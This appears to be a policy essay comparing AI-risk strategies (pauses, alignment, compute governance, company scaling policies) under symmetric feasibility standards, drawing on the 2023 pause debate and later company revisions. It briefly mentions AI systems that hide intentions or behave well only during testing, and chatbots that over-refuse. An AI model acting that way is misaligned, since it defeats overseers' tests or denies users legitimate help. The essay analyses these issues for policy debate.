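# Judging Strategies for Reducing AI Risk by the Same Feasibility Standards

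## What feasibility means and how a comparison becomes unfair

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm, either because systems act against their developers' intentions or because people misuse them. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several strategies for reducing that risk, and much of their disagreement is about feasibility, meaning whether anyone could carry a strategy out and whether it would then work. A common complaint is that people hold some strategies to a much stricter standard than others. Suppose an adviser tells a minister that halting the development of more capable AI is impossible because governments will never agree to it. The adviser then recommends relying on a company's plan for keeping its future systems safe, although the plan depends on methods that nobody has invented yet. Both proposals lack something essential, but the adviser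 rejects only the halt for that reason and assumes the missing methods will be developed.

People on the other side of the debate can make the same mistake. A campaigner for a halt may demand proof that safety methods will never fail, but assume that rival states would keep a treaty that each could gain by breaking.

Four strategies come up most often. A pause is an enforced halt or cap on developing more capable AI, by one company, one country or many. Technical alignment is research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Compute governance means that a government controls who gets the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, or monitors how owners use them, to steer development. Post-incident response means acting, or tightening rules, after an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. It depends on a timely warning shot, meaning an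 incident alarming enough to change policy but small enough to recover from.

The four strategies overlap. For example, a pause across several countries needs verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping to an agreed limit, and one way to do this is to monitor chips. Many people want some of each strategy but disagree about which to rely on most.

### Yes or no, or more and less

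Roughly, a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from that idea and develop it into two tests, which Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes in full. One is a yes-or-no test. An actor can feasibly bring about an outcome only if doing so would break no hard constraint, such as a law of logic or of nature, which holds always and everywhere. The other test is a matter of degree. It is more feasible for actor X to bring about outcome O₁ than for actor Y to bring about outcome O₂ when

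P(O₁ | X tries) > P(O₂ | Y tries),

where P stands for probability and the bar means "given that". These probabilities take account of soft constraints, such as a hostile legislature or a shortage of engineers, which vary with the circumstances.

The comparison allows for different actors and different outcomes, which suits the AI debate, where one might want to compare a pause by governments with an alignment programme by a company. It also helps to interpret claims that a strategy is "impossible". No known law of nature forbids a treaty, and nobody has shown that one forbids reliable AI systems. Someone who calls either of them impossible nearly always means that it is improbable, and the listener is entitled to ask how improbable, for whom, and by when.

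In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith considers the yes-or-no sense of feasibility almost useless in politics, because it can only rule options out, and choosing among the rest requires ranking them. In the paper's example, a vineyard's grapes must be picked before they rot. A fruit-pickers' union working nearby would very probably manage it, while a lone picker would very probably fail. Someone who hesitates to give any real event a probability of exactly zero has to call the harvest "feasible" in both cases, which leaves out the difference that matters to the vineyard's owner.

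A feasibility claim needs a date as well as a named actor, because some options expire, as when grapes rot. What an actor can do later also depends partly on what it does now. Lawford-Smith, for example, cannot speak Portuguese but can enrol in a class. Similarly, nobody has treaty inspectors or alignment methods in full today, but somebody could build them up over time. Readiness is how much of what a strategy needs (tools, institutions, knowledge) already exists and has passed some test. A strategy can have low readiness and still be quite feasible if effort reliably produces the kind of parts it is missing.

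### Unlikely to try and unlikely to succeed

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, propose that feasibility is a reasonable probability of success, conditional upon trying. They use the case of a lazy father to show that this differs from likelihood. He will almost certainly miss his daughter's hockey game because he will stay in bed, but he would get there if he tried. A person with no medical training, by contrast, would fail at brain surgery even if they tried. Southwood's survey of this literature, *The feasibility issue*, gives similar examples from government. Australia's government is strongly disposed not to resettle refugees onshore, though it would succeed if it tried, whereas it could not eradicate recreational drug use however hard it tried.

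Now take two invented cases from AI. A government already licenses large data centres and could stop the biggest training runs (the computations that produce new AI models) on its territory within a month, but its leaders have no wish to. Meanwhile a company has put its best researchers on alignment with a generous budget, and none of them knows a method that would work on systems more capable than people. The halt is unlikely because the government will not try. The alignment plan is uncertain although the company is trying as hard as it can. If nobody succeeds by accident, the chance that a strategy delivers is a product:

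P(it works) = P(the actor tries) × P(it works | the actor tries).

The adviser in the opening example judged the pause by will alone, and gave alignment credit for will without considering whether a method exists. Lack of will calls for persuasion or new incentives, while lack of a method calls for research.

The definition is hard to apply in some cases, partly because trying comes in degrees. Hamlin asks what it means to try to run 100 metres in a given time: turning up on the day and running flat out, or training for years beforehand? A summit that ends without a treaty is an attempt only in the weak sense, as is a safety team's six months of work on a leftover budget. A fair comparison has to assume equally serious attempts at each strategy. Southwood also describes a swimmer whose phobia of jellyfish is so severe that he cannot bring himself to attempt a rescue he would easily complete.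 It seems odd to call that rescue feasible. David Wiens raises a related objection in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, that an account of feasibility should include the barriers that stop people from trying.

Groups are the hardest case and the one that matters most for AI. Hamlin cites the philosopher Tomlin's remark that "individual won'ts lead (in some sense) to collective can'ts". If five countries must all halt together and one refuses, that country is merely unwilling, but its refusal is an obstacle to the group's success. So a critic who says that a worldwide pause would fail because one power won't join has made a relevant point about feasibility, provided the actor is the group. The same reasoning applies to companies. One laboratory may find a workable alignment method that a rival declines to use because it slows down the rival's products. If the intended outcome is that all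 the most capable systems are safe, the actor is again a group, and the rival's refusal is relevant to feasibility.

With these cautions, feasibility is the chance that a named actor who seriously tries will carry a strategy out and succeed. Political feasibility is a narrower concept, the chance that the people who must agree to a strategy will agree and keep to it. It affects both factors in the product above, because agreeing is part of trying and keeping to the agreement is part of succeeding.

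People sometimes call an option infeasible when they mean that its downsides are too great. Southwood objects that these are different questions, since an option with serious downsides may still be the best one left if the alternatives are worse. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, adds that people use feasibility claims for several purposes, including predicting what will happen, comparing options, allocating blame and deciding which proposals deserve discussion at all. Problems arise when people use a claim made for one purpose to serve another. For example, "Governments will probably not agree by 2028" may be a good prediction, but it does not follow that nobody should discuss an agreement. The inference is especially weak when the speaker is one of the people whose consent the agreement needs, because the speaker's own choice affects whether governments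 agree.

### Comparing imperfect arrangements

Economists and lawyers met the same problem earlier, in disputes over whether markets or governments should handle some task. Their answer was to compare real, imperfect arrangements with each other rather than with an ideal, a method called comparative institutional analysis. In *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole credits the economist Ronald Coase with making such comparison workable, and quotes his view that the choice is always between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

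In 1969 another economist, Harold Demsetz, described the opposite habit as the nirvana approach. An analyst looks for "discrepancies between the ideal and the real" and, on finding one, concludes that the real arrangement is inefficient. This is now usually called the nirvana fallacy, which means rejecting a real option because it falls short of an unavailable ideal. Demsetz was criticising Kenneth Arrow's work on invention and risk, in which he found three fallacies. In the 2025 essay *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang finds all three in proposals for regulating AI.

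Demsetz called one of these fallacies "the grass is always greener on the other side". Arrow had argued that government should pay for research because private firms invest too little in it, given the risk. Demsetz replied that studying private firms alone cannot show whether government would do better. Zhang sees the same gap in proposals to license or audit AI developers, whose supporters describe the failings of companies but never ask whether an agency with few technical staff and slow access to information would do better. People who demand human oversight of AI can make the same mistake if they list the errors of machines but not those of the human overseers. In the dispute over advanced AI, it is the same fallacy to favor a treaty only because companies cannot be trusted, or to rely on companies only because treaties cannot be trusted.

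The "free lunch" fallacy is to overlook what must be given up for a remedy. Arrow noticed that certain contracts for shifting risk were missing from the market. Demsetz said they might cost more to sell than they were worth. Zhang's example is China's 2023 interim rules for generative AI. Zhang reads their list of forbidden content as a standard of zero risk, which leaves users with chatbots that keep apologising and declining to answer.

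The last fallacy is "the people could be different". Insured people tend to take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Arrow treated this as a special defect of insurance, but Demsetz considered it a cost like any other, sometimes large enough to make going without insurance sensible. Zhang applies the point to a proposed legal duty for language models to tell the truth, when the people whose writing they learn from are often careless about the truth. Zhang also applies it to demands that machines explain their decisions more fully than human officials ever do.

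Public choice, the branch of economics that applies the tools used to study buyers and sellers to politicians and officials, turns this last point into a rule that analysts should assume the same motives in every institution they compare. An analyst who expects executives to cut corners under competitive pressure has to allow that ministers, inspectors and treaty negotiators also look after their careers and budgets. Hamlin points out that institutions depend on people with motives of their own and also shape those motives through incentives, so the same sort of person may still behave better in one post than in another. But an analyst who claims this has to show which incentive makes the difference.

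Zhang follows the method only in part. Zhang lists specific government failings, but examines much less closely the expectation that companies under sufficient market forces will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". Zhang does say that self-regulation works best where ordinary users can see the improvement, which limits the argument's scope. Customers leave a chatbot that gives bad answers, but they can't react in advance to a flaw that appears only once a far more capable system acts against its developers.

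Cole charges that a famous article Demsetz himself published in 1967, two years before he attacked the nirvana approach, is a perfect example of it. The article explains why private property replaces common property. Demsetz examined at length what it would cost the members of a community to agree on rules for a shared resource, including the cost of dealing with members who hold out for a better deal, and found it high. He then concluded in favour of private property without estimating what it would cost to divide the resource up. Cole adds that Demsetz may still have been right about private property, but his analysis was not enough to show it. A lopsided comparison can lead to the right answer, so finding an uneven standard in an argument does not show which strategy is best.

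The legal scholar Neil Komesar built a method on this lesson in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). He complained that scholars study a single institution, find fault with it, and recommend another that may fail for the same reasons. In one of his cases, which Cole retells, the legal scholar Richard Epstein wanted courts to compensate landowners far more often when regulation reduces the value of their land. Komesar concluded that this would take so many judges that the courts would change their basic character, and that most landowners might be better off putting up with the faults of legislatures. Cole warns that without this kind of accounting, policy goes in a circle, with market failures used to justify government intervention and government failures used to justify a return to the market.

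The blogger Scott Alexander has a broader term for uneven testing, the "isolated demand for rigour", which means holding one claim to a strict standard of proof while sparing comparable claims. The unevenness is hard to notice because the demand may be reasonable on its own. For example, it is fair to ask supporters of a treaty to show that it could catch a determined cheat. The demand becomes isolated when the same person never asks whether an alignment test could catch a system that behaves well only during testing.

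The solution is a symmetric standard, which means asking the same questions about every strategy and requiring the same level of proof. The answers may still differ a great deal. Someone may have a principled reason for unequal standards, such as the view that whoever builds a dangerous technology bears the burden of proof, but they then have to state and defend that reason.

### Six questions

Six questions turn this standard into something one can apply case by case.

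1. Who must act? "We" is too vague an answer. A company, a government and a group of rival governments have very different powers.
2. What must exist that does not yet? For a treaty this might be inspectors and tamper-resistant monitoring equipment; for alignment, a method and a way of telling whether it has worked.
3. How long would that take, against the time available?
4. What support does the strategy need, and what support does it have? Companies need the backing of investors and staff, much as governments need votes, so the question is not for politicians alone.
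5. What happens if the strategy partly works, or fails? Some failures merely waste effort. Others backfire, meaning that a strategy tried and failed, or only half achieved, adds risk of its own. A pause that only the careful companies observe could leave the careless ones ahead, and a half-working alignment method could persuade people to trust a system they should not.
6. What is the baseline? This is what people assume will happen if nobody adopts the strategy. A pause looks expensive beside a future in which AI development goes well unaided, and cheap beside one that ends in catastrophe.

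The answers do not add up to a ranking by themselves. For that, one also has to attach probabilities and values to them.

### The time available

The answer to the third question depends on when superintelligence might arrive, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much-discussed estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This is, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on by itself than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, their equivalent of superintelligence, will exist before 2028.

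Their main evidence was a report by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extrapolated several recent trends. Most of their simple models put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, and one, based on how much faster staff say AI makes them, put it in mid-2028.

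These forecasts change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one author's middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Even the most bullish member of the group then gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred in November.

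Tadepalli (2026) replied directly within two weeks, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, having at first largely endorsed METR's findings and then grown doubtful for two reasons. First, METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and getting from there to superiority in every field may depend on things such as collecting data outside AI research, about which METR's report has no evidence. Second, Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration without any help from AI.

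Tadepalli also distrusts the staff's reports of working up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure is probably too low, because the question compared the newest models with an older one rather than with no AI, and Tadepalli also expects the real effect to be larger. These objections weaken the case for 2027 but do much less to support a date decades away.

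Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, takes a similar position. He doubts the predicted speed and scale but accepts the direction, and he thinks the possibility that the boldest forecasters are right should weigh heavily in collective decisions. The recent record gives sceptics some reason for caution. In 2022, a panel of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts less so, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

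Either view of the dates allows a fair comparison of strategies, as long as the same date applies to all of them. If superintelligence may arrive within two years, a treaty or an alignment programme that needs five is too slow. If it is ten years away, both have ten years. However, the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a successful pause would push the date back and give every other strategy more time, whereas alignment research has to finish before superintelligence arrives, however soon the race makes that.

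## The 2023 pause letter and the company promises offered instead

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. It appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include all the key actors, and to be imposed by governments if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, work on existing systems could continue, and laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

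The letter specifies who must act but is vague about what they would need to do so. It calls for a verifiable pause without describing how to verify one. It also calls for AI systems to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard of proof in criminal trials, but sets no comparable standard for the pause, such as how sure anyone should be that a rival laboratory has stopped.

The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers. No leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training a GPT-5 and would not for some time, so for a while OpenAI may have been doing much of what the letter asked without agreeing to it. The public was more receptive. In the week after the letter, the polling company YouGov found that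 58–61% of American adults, depending on the wording, supported a pause on AI research. The research group Rethink Priorities got 51% when it repeated the poll. Answering a poll commits nobody to anything, so these results are weak evidence that voters would keep supporting a pause once they felt its drawbacks.

By the autumn it was hard to find anyone who would defend the six-month request. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) reports that the organisers of a debate on pausing AI could not get one person to argue for a six-month pause, although several participants had signed the letter. They had signed to support various stronger positions. Many of them thought the pause would change nothing, because companies already needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run.

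They also worried about compute overhang, a jump in capability when a pause ends. Chips keep improving during the pause, and once it lifts, every company uses the accumulated gains at once. Gradual progress lets developers find faults in fairly simple systems first, and a jump removes that chance.

The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Nora Belrose, a critic of pauses, noted that the computing power a given sum buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same sum would buy 2⁴ = 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years, but only 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as much after six months. Better training methods would add to this. Matthew Barnett, another critic, cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition halves every nine months, which gives a further factor of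 about 1.6 in half a year. The two factors multiply to roughly 1.8 for a six-month pause, leaving aside any extra chips the companies buy in the meantime. For comparison, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computing as GPT-3, by common estimates. Overhang is therefore a minor objection to the six-month pause in the letter, but a serious one to a ten-year pause that ends abruptly.

### The debate over a moratorium

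These arguments come mostly from the *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, a series of essays posted on the EA Forum that September. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Nearly all the participants thought AI could be very dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible and whether it would help.

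Belrose (2023), of the research group EleutherAI, made the fullest case against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Belrose argued that supporters of a pause bear the burden of proof, because society does not pause most new technologies, and then described three ways a pause could increase the risk of catastrophe.

Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. Researchers make progress by changing something, watching how a model behaves and correcting it, and a pause would confine them to models at GPT-4's level, which she thought they could already align pretty well. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. She considers most of the theory they produced useless or misleading. She also warned that the overhang could concentrate power in one or a few AI systems that improve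 too quickly for anyone to correct. Finally, she argued that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules, and that the least careful researchers would be the most likely to move.

Commenters objected most strongly to the first point, arguing that alignment research cannot fall further behind work on more capable systems if that work also stops. One commenter estimated that GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses. Belrose replied that she did not expect a return to pure theory, only a considerable drop in quality. That is a much weaker claim, and it leaves open whether several extra years of lower-quality research would be better than no extra years.

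The other two dangers depend on how strict the limit is and how many countries it covers. A commenter gave an example in which dangerous AI would first require a training run of 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. A cap at 10²³ would cover models weaker than GPT-4 and would soon be easy to evade. A cap at 10²⁸ would still delay the dangerous system, and few actors could afford to break it and rivals would gain less from doing so. The commenter concluded that pauses should have a high ceiling, but admitted that nobody knows where the danger begins.

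Belrose insisted on judging the pause that real governments would be likely to adopt rather than the one its supporters would design. She expected it to leave out major countries and exempt research on chips. This is the right method, and it is what Demsetz asked of Arrow, but it must also be applied to the alternative, which she judged more generously. She did defend her view of what happens without a pause. She expected capabilities to grow gradually, and she thought alignment promising because developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. But the essay lists ten ways a realistic pause would go wrong and doesn't list how realistic companies, racing one another, could go wrong even with these tools.

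Her conclusion depends less on her optimism about alignment than on her fear of tyranny, for which she offered no track record. In the comments she put the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1–2%, and the chance of tyranny, if the world really did enforce a pause, at roughly 30–40%. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, an enforced pause is the worse choice even if it removes the AI risk completely, and even on Alexander's much higher estimate of a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. Alexander thought the fear misplaced, because global treaties that fail usually go unsigned or don't work, and most people would stop supporting a ban once it threatened their laptops or their country's sovereignty. David Manheim, a policy researcher who favoured a moratorium, pointed out that none of the existing arms treaties had led to global tyranny.

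Manheim (2023) makes a more basic complaint in *What's in a Pause?*, that critics were attacking a proposal nobody in the debate was making. He too rejects the pause that Belrose attacks. He wrote that nobody could yet monitor an immediate temporary pause, let alone enforce it, and that a halt by one company or country would not be credible and would favour the least responsible developers. He wanted an agreement among many countries, with a standing body that could forbid dangerous systems and relax its rules as evidence of safety accumulated. As a first step, he proposed that every country pass a law that would ban, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. Alexander satirises the same misunderstanding in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a supporter keeps proposing a pause agreed between America and China while an opponent keeps replying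 that America must not pause alone.

Belrose answered that she had two separate objections. She thought Manheim would never get his global agreement, so efforts towards it would produce the partial pauses she had described, and she thought the agreement would be dangerous if he did get it. Both can be true, and the first is a fair argument because politicians often adopt a weaker version of what campaigners ask for. But the same reasoning applies to every proposal. Anyone who judges a moratorium by the weakened form it would most likely take must also ask what a company's safety promise will look like after a few years of competition.

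Barnett, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, feared that a pause might never end. He sorted past moratoria into those that were temporary and those that lasted. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms), and the American restrictions of 2014 on research that makes viruses more dangerous were also temporary. But a 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning have no end in sight. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett gave a 10–50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed date for ending the restrictions.

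The examples show that a temporary ban can last. They are less helpful for explaining why it lasts, since few countries stood to become rich or dominant by cloning people. Barnett made this point himself, arguing that AI would be so profitable that resisting it for decades would probably require a worldwide police state, especially as training gets cheaper. He estimated that 10²⁴ operations, which might one day be enough to train a human-level system, cost about $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made computer hardware eleven times more expensive, ordinary progress could bring the price back down within about a decade.

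He also thought a pause would likely be extended because nobody can prove a new system safe. An AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, and he doubted that anyone would meet a strict standard of proof within decades. If he is right, this is as serious a problem for technical alignment as for a pause, since developers who carry on would be releasing systems they cannot show to be safe. Barnett accepted this because he expected most advanced AI to turn out well without such proof. His case against a long pause therefore depends at least as much on this forecast as on the history of moratoria.

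Holly Elmore, who was already organising protests against AI companies, was the strongest advocate of a pause in the debate. She wanted a global moratorium on the most capable new models until it was safe to proceed. She thought this was practical because few organisations could train such models and nearly all of them depended on one chip designer, Nvidia. She accepted that overhang was a real danger, perhaps enough to make a pause a mistake, and suggested raising the permitted amount of computing on a schedule to avoid a sudden jump.

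Elmore judged her own side more leniently in one respect. She rejected "Align AI" as a slogan because misunderstandings of it could lead to bad policy, yet she wrote that campaigning for a pause could begin at once because nobody had to settle the exact policy first. A vague demand for a pause can also lead to bad policy, including the partial pauses that worried Belrose. Campaigners may have a slogan before the inspectors, thresholds and penalties needed for a pause are ready.

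After the debate, Manheim thought a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, and a ten-year delay more plausible than he had believed. He also concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, since people who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, while those who did not expect this were mostly open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

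### Who has to prove what

Belrose put the burden of proof on supporters of a moratorium. Elmore wanted it on the companies, arguing that they should have to show their products are safe before anyone else has to show they are dangerous. The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The evidence about future AI is very inconclusive, so deciding which side bears the burden nearly settles the argument.

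A commenter on Elmore's essay argued that inventors have historically been mostly free to proceed, and that governments restricted leaded petrol, asbestos and the pesticide DDT only after people had seen the harm. American law did not require proof that new drugs were safe until 1938. The commenter also argued that if the public had to approve every technology in advance, some safe ones would never arrive. In Russia, for example, 70% of people consider genetically modified food unsafe, although decades of research have found otherwise. Others replied that makers of houses, bridges and children's toys must meet safety standards before anyone uses them. They added that the makers of a system know it best, so excusing them from showing that it is safe gives them a bad incentive.

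History cannot settle this, because societies have done both. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. The equivalent for AI is to compare an unnecessary pause with a necessary pause that never happens. An unnecessary pause would delay new medicines and economic growth and might leave behind an oppressive regulator, while failing to pause when necessary might end in an irreversible disaster. How much weight each deserves depends on how likely it is. The two sides disagree about that, and Belrose and Elmore each put the burden of proof where it suits their own forecast.

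One commenter proposed splitting the burden of proof. Those who are worried must first show that AI could in principle be dangerous, which the commenter thought they had done, and then the makers of each system must show that it is safe. This works well for licensing, where the law needs a default and the maker holds most of the information, but not for choosing between strategies, because carrying on as before is also a strategy that can fail. Manheim wrote that any decision, including one to move slowly on regulation, "needs to be justified, not excused". By that standard, Belrose had to give as much evidence that development without a pause would go well as she asked of her opponents, and supporters of a moratorium had to give evidence that a moratorium would hold.

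### Promises to stop at a threshold

A few days after the debate, another option, the responsible scaling policy, began to attract support. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines it as a policy in which an AI company states which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models or building more capable ones until those protections improve. In practice, the company periodically tests its models for particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the company needs stronger safeguards, such as better security against theft, and if it does not have them, it pauses until it does.

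In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023), a researcher at Anthropic, argued that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were the better kind of pause. He welcomed the campaign for a pause but complained that it lacked a coherent policy, while RSPs were a concrete policy that companies could adopt immediately. RSPs also addressed some of the objections to the letter, because researchers would have more capable models to study before any halt, and the halt would come when test results gave a reason for it.

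It resembles what Alexander calls a surgical pause, which begins just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts as long as the leader can stop without losing its lead. If the West is two years ahead of China, it can stop for slightly less than two years. This requires knowing when the danger is near and how long the lead is, and nobody is sure of either. Another participant in the discussion compared the method to walking towards a cliff in thick mist and planning to stop at the last moment. Others replied that every round of tests gives a clearer view of how near the danger is.

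So company policies also depended on tests that did not yet exist, which would have to reliably detect danger in systems more capable than any yet built. When a critic raised this, Hubinger answered that he was not predicting that anyone would solve the problem, only describing one way for things to go well. Every such story, he said, had to assume that somebody solved a problem nobody could yet solve, and he thought rejecting his for that reason alone was "an extremely unfair criticism". He had a point, but supporters of a treaty could say the same about inspection methods. In 2023 both strategies depended on measurements that nobody could yet make, and supporters of company policies were allowed to assume that theirs would become possible.

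Two other supporters were open about the compromise. Paul Christiano, whose research centre had housed the team that became METR, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even very good company policies would leave some of the risk in place, and that a lasting, global, well-enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce it further. He thought such a pause would be politically and practically difficult and very costly, so he did not want it to be the only option. He expected company policies to bring most of the benefit, appeal to people with a wider range of views, and make later regulation easier. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote in October 2023 that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. Since it was not, he was unsure whether a partial pause would help, and he preferred policies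 that people could agree on even if they disagreed about the size of the danger.

Neither of them thought promises would be enough. METR also expected voluntary commitments to fall short, and described the policies as a first step that concerned laboratories could take on their own. The case for feasibility was mostly about that first step.

The sharpest critic was Simeon Campos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk. He compared the policies with risk management in older industries, where a company is supposed to state how much risk it will accept, as a probability of a given amount of harm, and show that it stays below that level. The AI policies listed capabilities and safeguards but gave no such figure, so outsiders could not tell how much risk a company would accept. He also disliked the name, which suggests that building ever more capable systems is responsible,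 and he feared that governments would conclude that companies had the problem under control. A commenter on Hubinger's post asked for commitments that outsiders could check, such as naming in advance the tests and the score at which training would stop.

Campos's demand for a number is hard to meet for an event that has never happened, and the 2023 letter would not meet it either. His worry about governments suggests that a weak company promise could do harm by persuading ministers that no law is needed.

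Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, objected to the demand for a pause on political grounds. Others accused safety researchers of wanting AI progress to stop but calling this infeasible in public, and of advocating milder measures so that people would take them seriously. If enough experts do this, politicians will find little expert support for a pause, which makes the prediction of infeasibility partly self-fulfilling. The prediction may still be correct, but this is a reason to ask how much of the missing support would come from people who privately favour a pause.

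### What the companies did with their promises

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those biologists use for handling dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than its safeguards improved, and to wait until the safeguards caught up. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a system if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

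Supporters of the policies were right that companies would sign up. Within eight months of Anthropic's announcement, this approach had more industry backing than the letter's six-month pause ever got.

Anthropic also acted on its policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its third level as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon. This is good evidence that a written threshold can lead a company to prepare safeguards in time, but not that a company would stop, because the safeguards were ready and Anthropic could release the model on schedule.

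Competition was already affecting the promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including announcing the adjustment publicly. Even so, the least careful competitor could now influence how strict OpenAI's limits were.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It said that dangerous levels of capability had proved harder to identify than it had hoped, because test results were often ambiguous, and that governments had been slow to act. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers. And it argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections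 would determine how fast the industry moved, which could leave the world less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

The last of those reasons is almost exactly Manheim's 2023 objection to a halt by a single company. Everyone could have raised it when company policies were competing with a moratorium for support. Critics of the moratorium did so freely, asking what would happen if some countries refused to join. Few supporters of company policies asked as insistently what would happen if some companies refused, or if one that had agreed began to fall behind. The policies seemed more feasible partly because people judged them on whether companies would adopt them, which is easy, but judged the moratorium on whether everyone would keep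 to it under pressure.

There are two defences of the 2023 judgement. Christiano and METR had presented the policies as a stage on the way to regulation, and Anthropic's complaint about slow governments suggests that regulation was the stage that failed. The parts of the policies that did not require stopping have also lasted. Anthropic still tests its models and publishes the results, which may be quite valuable even if it is much less than a pause.

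Reports in July 2026 said that an internal pause at OpenAI had ended. A pause inside one company is the easiest kind to begin and to end, because it requires no treaty or inspectors and the company can resume whenever it chooses. Outsiders have little way to check whether the reason for stopping has gone away.

By June 2026 Anthropic was speaking in favour of a pause that several developers could verify. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*, Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily stopping AI development so that society and alignment research could keep up. They proposed that the leading laboratories form a partnership to monitor one another, much as countries do with the spread of nuclear weapons, and stressed that the world does not have decades to arrange it. Some people in the technology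 industry called this self-serving because Anthropic had begun preparing to go public. Anthropic could have mixed motives and still be right about what a workable pause requires. But supporting the option commits it to less than its 2023 policy did, because it has to stop only if its rivals do.

The company that had done most to promote unilateral promises thus came to accept a condition that Manheim and other supporters of a moratorium had insisted on from the beginning, that a pause must bind competitors at the same time. This does not show that a moratorium was the more feasible plan. No government tried a general pause on advanced AI in these years, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught cheats, whether the work would have moved abroad or whether an overhang would have built up. Governments did not impose a pause in more than three years, despite a prominent letter and favourable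 polls, which is some evidence against its political feasibility in that period. Company promises have a longer record of failures because companies made them and had to operate under them.

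## OpenAI's four-year plan to align superintelligence and the plans that followed

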